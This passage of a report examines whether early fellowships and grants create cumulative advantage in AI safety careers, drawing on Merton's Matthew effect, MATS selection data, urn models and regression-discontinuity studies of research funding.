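# Cumulative advantage and the Matthew effect in early AI safety careers

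## What is the Matthew effect, and how do careers in AI safety begin?

The Matthew effect is the tendency of people who are already recognized to gain more recognition, even when their work is no better than that of others who receive less. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, which says that whoever has will get more, and whoever has not will lose even what he has. Sociologists first described the effect in science, where famous researchers got most of the credit for work they had done with unknown ones.

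AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people enter the field through a fellowship, working for a few months under an established researcher. The fellowship gives them a mentor, a reference and a line on their CV, all of which the next selection committee sees. Outsiders can't easily tell whether people who got a fellowship early do well because of their ability or because of the fellowship.

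### Merton's observation

The term dates from Robert K. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, drew mainly on interviews that Harriet Zuckerman had recorded with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates repeatedly said that eminent scientists, themselves included, got too much credit and unknown ones too little. One physicist said the world "tends to give the credit to [already] famous people."

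Famous scientists may get more credit because they do better work, so Merton concentrated on situations where the work is roughly equal. Coauthors of a joint paper share one result, yet readers remember the name they already know. When two people make the same discovery independently, the better-known one usually gets the credit. One laureate told of a man who had an idea for an experiment but couldn't find anybody willing to run it. He became "a footnote" after others did the experiment and won the Nobel Prize.

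Merton also retold a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh. A committee of the British Association rejected one of his manuscripts when his name was missing from it, because they thought the author was a crank. They recognized its merits after they learned who had written it.

Merton's sequel, *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), describes a case with citation counts. The geneticists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two papers back to back from fully joint work, and each was senior author of one. Lewontin was much better known to their readers. His paper received about 525 citations and Hubby's about 310, a gap the two men attributed to the Matthew effect. They may have been right, but Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results of applying it, so readers may simply have found the results more useful.

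Merton argued that the laureates were credible because they had benefited from the effect and so had no grievance. That is reasonable, but interviews with the winners of one prize cannot show how large the effect is, and Merton conceded that almost nobody knew how often editors and referees judged papers by the author's name. The 1968 paper supplied a concept and some telling cases from physics, chemistry and medicine. It also became an example of the effect itself, since by 1973 Merton had decided that it relied so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that she should have been its co-author.

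Merton himself extended the idea from credit to resources, observing that universities with a record of excellence receive far more research money and that their prestige attracts the most promising students. Six American universities awarded 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of those earned by future Nobel laureates. Within twenty years, other scholars had applied the term in education, social policy, management and the study of ageing. A current glossary entry, *Matthew effect (in science)* by Kalandadze, Baker and colleagues, covers both funding and credit, and lists early-career researchers with a prestigious fellowship alongside eminent researchers as people who get more than their share.

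### Matthew effect, cumulative advantage and sorting

This wider usage combines things that need separate names. In the strict sense, a Matthew effect occurs when past recognition or reward raises the chance of receiving more, for people or work of equal quality. For example, two applicants might send a funder equally good proposals, and the funder might choose the one who has held a well-known fellowship because of the fellowship's name.

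Cumulative advantage is the wider process in which an early lead grows over time. For example, a student who happens to live near a good laboratory might start research a year before a classmate. The extra year gets the student a place on a better project, where there is more to learn, and by graduation the gap has doubled. The student with the head start really is the better researcher by then, so the gap didn't come from anyone misjudging either student. Merton allowed that such a lead may begin in ability, position or resources, and expected the gap to widen until some opposing process dampened it.

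The rival explanation is sorting, which holds that people who succeed early keep succeeding because they were more able from the start. On this view, a strong programmer wins a fellowship in spring and a job in autumn because both selection committees recognized the same talent, and the programmer would have been offered the job even without the fellowship.

Cumulative advantage and sorting, in which institutions select the most talented people, produce the same CV. Merton reported that the twelve leading American universities kept on their faculties 70% of the future Nobel laureates they had trained, compared with 28% of their other PhDs. Staying at a rich university may have helped those scientists win, or the universities may have been able to tell who was good. Merton's own account of the figures credits the universities with spotting exceptional talent early.

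The same ambiguity applies to early access, meaning a mentor, fellowship, grant, reference or institutional name obtained at the start of a career. A fellowship may impress people who later evaluate its holder, teach the holder something, or only reflect ability the holder already had. If it teaches the holder something, it can produce cumulative advantage without a Matthew effect in the strict sense.

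Merton argued that schools and universities reward people who are bright for their age, and so lose some who would have matured later. In one sample of 120 university physicists, thirty started slowly, and five of those became highly productive. Merton noted that whether to call this "only five" or "as many as 17 percent" is a matter of judgment. The sample also leaves out everyone who gave up.

### The way into AI safety

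AI safety work requires no licence or degree, but a rough sequence of steps into the field has formed. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide, describes these steps for people who want a research job. The first is an introductory course of five or six days from BlueDot, a training organisation. The next is technical training, especially ARENA, a month-long course in the engineering of modern language models that people can attend in person or work through alone.

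Part-time research programmes come next. The largest, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), pairs newcomers with mentors for three months of remote, unpaid work. SPAR offered more than 130 projects for spring 2026. According to the guide, these programmes are the place to get a first research result, and most people will probably need several rounds.

Full-time paid fellowships are a level above these. The best known is MATS, now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, which runs for 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. Each fellow joins a stream, which is a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors choose their own fellows. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and roughly 80% of recent applicants got one. The Anthropic Fellows programme, run by the maker of the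 Claude models, lasts four months and assigns fellows mentors from the company's staff.

People who leave a job to move into AI safety can apply for a career-transition grant from funders such as BlueDot or the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The guide estimates that the move takes several months if all goes well and a year or more in the median case.

The fellowships often lead to first jobs. Anthropic reports that more than 35% of its past fellows went on to work there full-time, and MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. These figures don't show how much the fellowships themselves helped, because both programmes pick people who already looked likely to get such jobs. The same problem makes it hard to tell whether one fellowship helps people get the next.

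The programmes are also formally linked. MATS advises applicants to join programmes such as SPAR first and to cultivate credible references. Astra, a fellowship at the Berkeley research centre Constellation, accepts the same references and coding-test score as MATS, according to an applicant's account, yeedrag's *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). A strong reference or test score can therefore help an applicant with both fellowships.

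### How hard it is to get in

People usually cite an acceptance rate of about 20% for SPAR's autumn 2025 round. SPAR's *Advice for applying* breaks the rate down by how many projects a person applied to: 13% for one or two, 20% for three to five, and 33% for six to ten. Each extra application adds a chance of acceptance, but people who apply to more projects may also be more determined or better prepared. Competition also varied widely within the round, with 249 applications for one project and five for another.

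MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 4.3% rate counts everyone who entered the first stage; among those who completed every stage, the rate was about 7%. The summer 2026 rate was 5.7%, which is between the two 2025 rates and so is weak evidence of a change in either direction.

MATS received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 1,296 for the previous cohort, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Some of the increase may be because MATS had shortened its form to an hour or two of work.

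The best available figure for Anthropic Fellows is second-hand. The *Roadmap* guide reports 32 participants from more than 2,000 applications in autumn 2025, an acceptance rate of at most 1.6%. Later in 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 14 fellows from 240 applications, or just under 6%.

These rates exaggerate the difficulty for any one person, because people apply to many programmes. yeedrag applied to seven for 2025 and 2026 and received offers from three. One of the three, SPAR, first sent a rejection. Two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag were surprised and got in touch, and SPAR's organisers corrected the result, which came from a misunderstanding of the selection procedure. Other applicants get no such help. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* is by someone who prioritised applications for about seven months of 2025 and concluded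 that entry-level positions were practically impossible for entry-level people to get.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 cohort

MATS has published unusually detailed data on how it selects applicants. Before summer 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants. The summer 2026 round was the first with a central review, and MATS (2026) describes that review stage by stage.

Applicants to MATS first submitted their background and motivation and picked broad research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum bar, and language models then graded the remaining applications against rubrics. In the empirical track, by far the largest, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS multiplied the research skills score by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the relevant streams.

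Under that multiplier, an applicant with full marks for research in a distant field loses a fifth of the maximum total score. People who already have some experience close to AI safety therefore start ahead, as one would expect from cumulative advantage. Still, rewarding relevant experience is sensible and is not a Matthew effect.

About 600 empirical applicants passed this stage. They and the survivors from other tracks then applied to particular streams, whose mentors set tests, held interviews and ranked the people they wanted. The exact counts for all tracks come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

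| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the language-model screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Drew a test, interview or ranking from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Won a ranking from at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The last two rows leave 63 people whom at least one stream wanted enough to rank, but who were put on the waiting list. Merton called this position "the 41st chair". The French Academy has forty seats, and he used the phrase for people who were as good as its members but had no seat, such as Descartes and Molière. When the number of places is fixed, some exclusions are weak evidence about quality. The 63 may have been somewhat weaker than the 126, but a larger budget or a few more mentors would have let some of them in.

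### Why early access might count for more in AI safety

Merton's evidence came from large, old sciences with thousands of laboratories. Applying it to AI safety assumes that mentors and funders rely on well-known names much as scientists did in the 1960s. Some features of the field suggest they might rely on them more. Both ideas are hypotheses that the selection data so far do not test.

Mentors are scarce. For summer 2026, MATS planned for 100 mentors and had more than 2,200 applicants. If a few dozen well-known researchers supply much of the field's training and many of its references, failing to work with any of them early on could set someone back more than missing out on one professor would in chemistry. But applicants can soon try again, since MATS now runs three fellowships a year and says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times before.

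There are also few funders. The MATS advice page names only six, plus a short list of others, for people who want to pursue independent research or build their skills. One of the six, Coefficient Giving, also pays for career transitions and for at least one of the part-time fellowships. In a field with many independent funders, one panel's mistake tends to have little lasting effect. With few funders, an early judgment, favourable or not, may affect a person's later grants. But a small group of specialist funders may also know applicants' work well enough to rely less on reputation than a large general agency would.

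Finally, the work is hard to judge. MATS reports that across three earlier cohorts, application data accounted for 8% to 34% of the variation in the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who won a place with OpenAI's safety team for autumn 2026 after rejections from eight of nine streams and two other fellowships, and who suspected that a well-known coauthor on a mathematics paper had helped. When judges cannot easily see quality, they have more reason to look for other signs of it. Readers in Merton's day did so with far less at stake. In a study by the American Psychological Association, the author's identity guided 15% to 23% of psychologists' choices of what to read.

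## How can a small early lead become a large gap?

Merton's laureates described people who were already unequally famous. Large gaps can also open between people who start out identical, even when they are judged fairly. A few simple models make this precise.

### Pólya's urn

The best-known model of cumulative advantage is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If red stands for a success, such as an accepted application, and blue for a failure, each success makes the next one more likely, even though nothing about the person has changed.

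The first ball is red half the time. When it is, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the chance of a second red is two thirds. The probability of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues have the same probability, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After any number of draws, every possible count of reds is equally likely. In the long run, the share of red is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a thousand identical people went through this process, their success rates would spread evenly from near 0% to near 100%.

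The share of red balls in each urn also settles down, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. One extra red ball moves the share from 50% to 67% when the urn holds two balls, but only to 50.5% when it holds a hundred. In a career, good luck in the tenth year likewise does little to make up for bad luck in the first.

If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the final share of red stays near one half. Its standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is about 0.11, and about 95% of runs end between 0.29 and 0.71. The colour drawn first ends up in the majority 75% of the time in the small urn, but only 59% of the time in this larger one.

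The starting balls can stand for what evaluators already know about a person. An undergraduate with no publications resembles the small urn, and an engineer with ten years of visible work resembles the large one. Early luck therefore matters most when evaluators know little about someone, as with many applicants to AI safety programmes. But the comparison assumes that an earlier acceptance makes committees favour a person, just as drawing a ball of one colour makes that colour more likely to be drawn again, and the urn model is not evidence that committees behave this way.

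Feedback weaker than the urn's can also produce lasting gaps. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) analyses a model of two groups that start out identical. Members of whichever group is ahead are slightly more likely to reach high status. Chance eventually puts one group ahead, and this slight advantage turns its lead into a large and stable one. The model runs over generations, so we can infer little from it about how fast this could happen within one career.

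### Adding and multiplying

Whether an early lead grows depends on how later gains relate to it. In additive growth, later gains don't depend on the lead. Suppose one researcher has two papers, another has one, and each publishes two more a year. After five years they have twelve and eleven, and few people would notice the one-paper gap.

Under multiplicative growth, each person gains in proportion to what they already have. Daniel Rigney's *What Is the Matthew Effect?* illustrates this with two bank accounts, one holding $1,000 and the other $100, that both earn 10% a year. After ten years the gap has grown from $900 to $2,335, but the larger account is still ten times the smaller. Rigney calls this a relative Matthew effect because both savers get richer, and reserves "absolute" for cases where the poorer one loses. In this report, both count as cumulative advantage because neither depends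 on anyone being misjudged.

The ratio itself grows only if those who have more grow at a faster rate. Matjaž Perc's review *The Matthew effect in empirical data* (2014) gives an example of three circles whose sizes are squared at every step. Circles of 5, 4 and 3 become 25, 16 and 9, then 625, 256 and 81. The largest goes from 1.7 to 7.7 times the size of the smallest. Perc presents this as growth in proportion to size, but it is much faster than the growth of the bank accounts. Lynn and Espy's *Cumulative advantage* (2021) also separates constant from variable rates of growth, and the difference matters a good deal when someone claims that a first fellowship "compounds".

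The sociologists Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich distinguished these meanings in a 2006 review. Their general definition, which Rigney quotes, is that "a favorable relative position becomes a resource that produces further relative gains." In the strict form of cumulative advantage, what a person has now directly raises how much they gain next, as with compound interest. In weaker forms, the gap grows without this direct effect.

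If a mentor's help is worth one extra paper a year, a researcher with a mentor will be ten papers ahead of an equally able colleague without one after ten years. If the mentor then retires, the gap stops growing in the weak form of cumulative advantage. In the strict form it keeps growing, because the extra papers help the researcher attract students and money. Giving everyone a mentor would therefore stop the gap from growing in the weak form, but in the strict form it would come too late for anyone already behind.

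*Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment* lists three ways a small lead can grow: higher returns on larger initial resources, longer exposure to good or bad conditions, and one status leading to the next. The third is the easiest to see in AI safety, where a part-time programme can provide the reference someone needs for a full-time one. The effect of an early setback can also depend on a person's background. In a study of American four-year colleges, Pfeffer and Goldrick-Rab found that unfavourable early choices harmed disadvantaged students more than others. If that held in AI safety, a rejection would do more damage to an applicant with no savings and no contacts than to one with both.

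Bask and Bask (2015), in *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis*, propose a way to measure how strongly a process magnifies small differences. They take two nearly identical starting states and measure the rate, λ, at which the distance between them grows. If λ is positive, a small distance multiplies by about e^λ each period, so a λ of 0.1 doubles it in about seven periods. If λ is negative, small differences fade. They note that the process must have limits, since nobody becomes infinitely rich. A small field reaches such limits early because one person can hold only one job at a time and supervise only so many students.

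### Why outcomes alone cannot separate cause from sorting

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a fellowship and researchers later check who got a job in the field. These are invented numbers.

| | Applicants | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won the fellowship | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Did not win | 950 | 90 | 9.5% |

In story A, the organisers chose the 50 winners by lottery, so winners and losers were equally able on average. The fellowship roughly doubled a winner's chance of being hired.

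In story B, the fellowship has no effect. Of the 1,000 applicants, 200 are able and 800 are less able. Employers hire 30% of the able applicants and 5% of the less able ones. The organisers pick 30 able applicants and 20 less able ones. Employers hire 9 of the able winners and 1 of the less able winners, for a total of 10. Among the applicants who don't win, they hire 51 of the 170 able people and 39 of the 780 less able people, for a total of 90.

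Both stories produce the same table, and a larger sample wouldn't help because the percentages would stay the same. To tell the stories apart, researchers need information that isn't in the table. If they could measure ability, they would find that, in story B, able winners and able losers did equally well. Or they could persuade the organisers to choose winners by lottery. In story B, a lottery would pick about 10 able people and 40 others, and only 5 of the 50 winners would get jobs.

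The alumni figures that MATS and Anthropic publish give only the top row of this table. A comparison with rejected applicants would add the second row, but both explanations would still fit the data. Adjusting for application scores would help to the extent that the scores measure what employers look for.

Economists, following James Heckman, call the two explanations state dependence and heterogeneity. For example, people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. This may be because unemployment itself harms them, by eroding their skills or putting off employers (state dependence), or because they already differed from other workers (heterogeneity). In careers, heterogeneity corresponds to sorting, and state dependence covers both cumulative advantage and the Matthew effect in the strict sense.

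Following people for longer does not settle the matter, because Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023) proved in *Inferring Cumulative Advantage from Longitudinal Records* that full histories of success have the same problem as a single table. *Dynamic work trajectories and their interplay with family over the life course* describes one attempt to use such histories, a method that divides wage inequality into random variation, differences between people's own trajectories, and a cumulative part.

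Their simplest case uses Pólya's urn. In a rival model, each person has a fixed talent p, which is their chance of success at every attempt, and talents are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Earlier successes don't change p. Someone who succeeds at the first attempt is probably one of the more talented, so their chance of succeeding again is two thirds, as in the urn. In general, after s successes in n attempts, the chance of success on the next attempt is (s + 1)/(n + 2) in both models. Each sequence of successes and failures has the same probability in both, so no statistical test on the sequences can tell the models apart.

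The models predict different effects from interventions. Suppose a funder picks newcomers at random and gives them a first success. In the urn model, their chance of a second success rises from one half to two thirds. In the talent model, it stays at one half because a randomly assigned success is not evidence of talent.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues extended the result well beyond urns. For any model based on talent and luck, some model without talent makes the same predictions. The reverse also holds if the effect of talent is allowed to change over time. Models that mix talent and luck in different proportions can also fit equally well.

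Their next example used real data from an experiment in which people could download any of 48 unfamiliar rock songs. In one condition, nobody could see what others had downloaded, so a song's popularity could not lead to more downloads. An urn model still fitted the downloads very well. Anyone who saw those data without knowing how the experiment worked could have taken them for proof of cumulative advantage.

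"Talent" in these proofs means any unobserved difference between people, even one that doesn't resemble talent in the ordinary sense. A model that fits the data may still be implausible for other reasons. Gelastopoulos and colleagues conclude that the main solution is to use experiments or close substitutes, such as regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff.

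### A stable personal factor

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) offers the main rival to cumulative advantage as an account of scientific careers. It analysed the publications of 2,887 physicists, along with data from other fields. In its model, a paper's citations after ten years equal Q × p. Q is specific to each scientist and stays the same throughout a career, while p is luck and takes a new value for every paper. If one physicist's Q is twice another's, the same luck brings twice the citations. People who publish more also get more draws of p, and so a better chance of a very large value.

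Scientists usually publish most when they are young, so they have more chances of a hit then. Once Sinatra and colleagues accounted for this, they found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers, a pattern called the random impact rule. For a physicist with forty papers, the third and the thirty-third each have a 1-in-40 chance of being the most cited.

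The rule is evidence against the simplest kind of cumulative advantage. If every hit raised the citations of all later papers, the best paper would tend to come late. But Pólya's urn also follows the rule, because it gives the same probability to any reordering of the same results, so two reds and then a blue are as likely as a blue and then two reds. Gelastopoulos and colleagues constructed a model that makes the same predictions as the Q model without any Q. In their model, the expected success of the next paper is a weighted average of a common starting value and the scientist's own record so far. They consider the Q model more natural, because theirs works only if luck becomes less variable with every paper, for no obvious reason.

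Sinatra and colleagues say their model separates productivity, ability and luck, and report that it accurately predicts later citations and prizes. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), which applies the model outside science, defines Q, the measure of ability, by the success of a person's earlier works. Anything that raises a scientist's citations by a constant factor therefore counts as ability, including a popular subfield, a famous university or a well-known supervisor. If early access arrives before the first paper and its benefit lasts, it will look like a stable personal trait. So a constant Q rules out a lead that keeps growing from paper to paper, but not a large, permanent boost at the start.

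*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) offers a sharper critique. It objects to the alternative that Sinatra and colleagues chose to compare their model with, in which each paper's impact is a random draw from all papers by all scientists, and doubts that anyone held that view. It cites work on misprints suggesting that researchers copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. Copying brings cited papers more citations whatever their merit, and the critique concludes that success in science could be completely random, though it doesn't show that it is.

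The idea that scientists differ in stable ways is older than the Q model. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, describe the "sacred spark" hypothesis that some scientists are superb from the beginning. Cumulative advantage should make a group of scientists more unequal as they age, but it doesn't easily explain large differences among the youngest. Those differences might still come from help that some of them got as students.

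Kwiek and Roszka studied 144,314 Polish scientists from 1992 to 2021. In every period and discipline, the most productive tenth published a disproportionate share of the articles in top journals. This could be because some scientists have more ability and drive (the "sacred spark" hypothesis), because journals favour well-known authors, or both.

### Hot streaks

If Q is constant, a scientist's two best papers should be no closer together than expected by chance. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, tested this on 20,040 scientists, 3,480 artists and 6,233 film directors. They confirmed that each of a person's three biggest hits falls at random in the sequence of their work, but found that the hits cluster together. A scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to appear back to back as they would be in a random order.

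Their explanation is that most people perform well above their usual level for a period and then return to it. About 90% of the scientists had at least one of these streaks, and 68% of those had just one. A scientist's streak typically lasted 3.7 years and could start at any point. People's work was more successful during a streak, though they didn't produce more of it.

Streaks of hits fit poorly with lasting cumulative advantage, though they may look like the Matthew effect, with one hit bringing attention to the next. Lasting advantage would keep people at the higher level, but most fall back. The biggest hit was also about as likely to come before the second biggest as after it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a person may find one very good idea and get several works out of it. A few good years in a well-funded group could produce the same pattern, and citation data don't distinguish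 between the two explanations.

Promotion rules also seem to affect when people do their most successful work. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that the random impact rule held in every comparison sample, including scientists outside universities, but failed among faculty when their careers were lined up by the year they got tenure. AI safety careers are structured around short fellowships and extensions, so a rule derived from physicists' careers may not hold there either. If streaks of a similar length occur in the field, a committee that judges people on a single year's work will sometimes mistake a streak for a permanent difference.

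### What each model predicts after an early rejection

Suppose someone's first application fails. For simplicity, the urns in the table begin with an even chance of success.

| Model | Effect of the rejection on the next attempt | Later prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Urn with one ball of each colour | Chance falls from 50% to 33% | 25% chance of succeeding more often than not in the long run |
| Urn with ten balls of each colour | Chance falls from 50% to 48% | 41% chance of the same |
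| Multiplicative growth | The person starts from a smaller base | The ratio to those accepted stays the same, and the absolute gap widens |
| Sorting, including a constant Q | None, though the rejection is some evidence about ability | The same as if the person had been accepted |
| Hot streaks | None | The best period may still come at any time |

Real programmes accept far fewer than half of their applicants, which changes the urn model's result. An urn with one red ball and nineteen blue ones gives a 5% chance of success, close to the MATS acceptance rate. A rejection lowers the next chance only to 4.8%, while an acceptance raises it to 9.5%. When acceptance rates are this low, most of the inequality comes from the increase in accepted applicants' later chances.

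Even that small penalty for rejection may be too large, because a CV lists the fellowships someone won but not their rejections. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, built this asymmetry into a model in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In Price's model, each success makes further success more likely but a failure has no effect, so rejected applicants keep the chances they had while successful ones pull ahead. That probably fits AI safety better than the standard urn model, except where the same organisers keep notes on past applicants.

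All these models assume that the person keeps trying. Lynn and Espy list self-selection among the mechanisms that can drive cumulative advantage on their own. A rejected applicant who gives up, for example, loses every later chance, including the chance of a hot streak. Publication records are a poor guide to how often people give up, because those who leave before their first paper never appear in them.

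## Does winning an early grant cause later success?

Funders keep records of the applicants they reject, including those who later give up, so researchers can follow the winners and losers of one competition for years. Many funders also score applicants, so researchers can identify those who almost tied. The best studies of this kind use data from public funders of science and medicine in Europe and North America, whose early-career applicants mostly have PhDs already.

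### How regression discontinuity works

Suppose a funder gets 100 proposals, can afford 20, and funds the ones that reviewers score highest. Comparing all 20 winners with all 80 losers would mix the effect of the grant with the effect of selection, since the winners may have been more likely to succeed even without the money.

If a funder awards 20 grants, the applicants ranked 20th and 21st are easier to compare. Their scores might be 8.31 and 8.29, and a slightly stricter reviewer could have reversed their order. Over many competitions, narrow winners and near misses should be about equally able, almost as if the funder had chosen between them at random.

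The person in 20th place is still probably a little better than the person in 21st, so researchers look at later success along the whole ranking. If only ability matters, success should rise gradually from the bottom to the top, with no bigger step from 21st to 20th than from 22nd to 21st. A jump only at the cutoff, the "discontinuity" in the method's name, suggests that the grant itself made a difference.

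Researchers also check that applicants just above and just below the cutoff are similar in ways the grant could not have changed, such as how many papers they had published before they applied. If that number differs sharply between the two groups, someone may have been moving favoured applicants over the cutoff.

Some funders don't follow their rankings strictly. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) explains that directors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can fund applications out of order. Crossing the funding line then makes a grant more likely but not certain, and researchers have to correct for this by dividing the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of funding. If the chance of funding goes from 20% to 80% at the line and some later outcome jumps by 3 points, the effect of the grant is 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points.

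Regression discontinuity measures the effect of a grant only for applicants near the cutoff. An outstanding applicant might recover from a rejection more easily than someone near the cutoff, and a weak applicant might benefit less from a grant.

### The Dutch grants

The Netherlands suits this method unusually well. The main source of funding for young Dutch scientists is a programme run by the research council NWO. It follows a strict cutoff, so every winner has a higher score than every loser. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied recent PhDs who applied for its €250,000 early-career grant. They compared those in the two places just above the cutoff with those in the two places just below.

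| Later outcome | Near misses | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much later funding as the near misses, a gap of about €180,000 excluding the first grant. After four years the gap was only €40,000. The two groups' later awards were about the same size, so the gap came mainly from the narrow winners winning more of them. A mid-career grant pays up to €800,000, so a 16-percentage-point higher chance of winning one is worth up to €128,000 on average.

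Sorting cannot easily explain these results. Applicants with neighbouring ranks had similar chances of winning a mid-career grant except at the cutoff, and Bol and colleagues found the effect among both women and men and across academic fields. They calculated that the €180,000 gap was 40% of the €450,000 difference in later funding between the best and worst applicants. The other 60% would be expected if better-ranked applicants also tended to be better at winning grants.

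Part of the gap exists because fewer near misses applied for a mid-career grant, though most had stayed in academia and in the country. In the table, 25% of near misses who applied won one (10 of 40), compared with 44% of narrow winners who applied (26 of 59). If near misses had applied as often as narrow winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won, narrowing the 16-point gap by 5 points. If narrow winners had applied only as often as near misses and kept their 44% success rate, the share who won would have fallen by about 8 points. The difference in applications therefore accounts for roughly 30% to 50% of the gap.

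The rest of the gap arose because panels chose narrow winners more often when they did apply. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the first grant had made its winners more productive, as there was no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two. This suggests that the recognition that comes with a grant swayed the panels, although Bol and colleagues allow that the winners may have used their extra time and money to write better proposals. If the winners did so, this part of the gap is cumulative advantage but not a Matthew effect in the strict sense.

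The success rates of 25% and 44% also need careful interpretation, because people chose whether to apply again. If only the more promising near misses reapplied, the panels favored earlier winners more strongly than the two rates suggest.

### A larger replication with a smaller effect

Traag and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the analysis on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders, three in Canada and one each in Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. Among all applicants, 26% of early winners received later-career funding, compared with 15% of early losers. Near the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%.

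Most of these funders have no exact cutoff, because panels discuss the scores before they decide. Traag and colleagues estimated where the line fell and took the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to it, which gave them 1,699 people. Given their model, there is an 8.7% probability that early winners near the line had no advantage or did worse. They report this as a p-value of 0.087, which is an unusual use of the term.

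These figures suggest that the first grant caused roughly a quarter or less of the winners' advantage, and that the rest reflects differences that existed before the grant. The raw gap is 11 points. Near the cutoff, the gap calculated from the rounded percentages is 2 points, or 18% of the raw gap, while Traag and colleagues put the effect at about 3 points, or 27%. This calculation assumes that a grant helps people far from the cutoff as much as people near it.

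The Dutch effect was 16 points, at least five times as large. Variation among funders may partly explain the difference. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, a summary from the institute that ran the replication, reports evidence of the effect "across all funders and countries", but the results for single funders varied. In Luxembourg, 46% of narrow winners got later funding, compared with 14% of near misses. That gap is bigger than the Dutch one, perhaps partly because Luxembourg's funder encourages follow-up applications. At Canada's health research agency, near misses did better, by 50% to 38%. Most of the differences at single funders were too uncertain to mean much.

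To look beyond the cutoff, Traag and colleagues used a statistical model to infer each applicant's quality from citations and review scores, then estimated the effect of an early grant among people of the same quality. Among applicants of average quality, 36% of early winners had applied again within five years, compared with 29% of early losers. Reviewers did not give the early winners higher scores and, if anything, gave them slightly lower ones, though that result depended on the funder and the model's assumptions.

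Narrow winners' extra applications could explain the whole gap in later funding near the cutoff. If near misses had applied 36/29 times as often, with the same success rate, the share who got later funding would have risen from 18% to about 22%. That is higher than the 20% of narrow winners who got it.

This seems to conflict with the Dutch result, where panels did favour earlier winners. The two results may be compatible, since a panel can consider past grants after reviewers have scored the applications. Both studies found that people who narrowly lose apply less.

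The journal eLife published the replication with three public reviews. One reviewer called the evidence for a Matthew effect "very strong and convincing". That description seems right for the finding that winners apply more, which held at almost every funder, but generous for the comparison near the cutoff. The same reviewer noted that the model does not account for the rise of new scientific fields or changes in what funders want. Another pointed out that nobody had explained the Austrian results, where 23% of all early losers got later funding but only 16% of early winners did. This reviewer also suggested, from anecdote, that some people give up because they conclude from a single rejection that the whole agency dislikes their work, when they were unlucky in their reviewers and would probably get different ones next time.

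Traag and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that they could follow people only within one funder. An applicant who narrowly missed a grant and then moved abroad, or found money elsewhere and flourished, looks the same in their data as one who gave up. The effect on whole careers may therefore be smaller than the effect they measured. Bol and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including grants from the European Research Council.

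### More money, but few extra papers

If early winners did better science because of their grants, later panels would have good reason to prefer them. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, tested for such an effect at the Medical Research Council, the UK's largest public funder of medical research. Between 2006 and 2016, 2,030 people applied to its early-career schemes, 859 reached the final panel and 408 won grants.

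The council's records of scores were incomplete, so Stavropoulou and Viney used propensity score weighting instead of comparing people just above and below a cutoff. They estimated each finalist's chance of winning from characteristics such as age, past publications and earlier funding, then gave more weight to the losers who most resembled the winners. The method can't adjust for anything missing from the records, such as the quality of the proposal, so some pre-existing differences between winners and losers probably remain.

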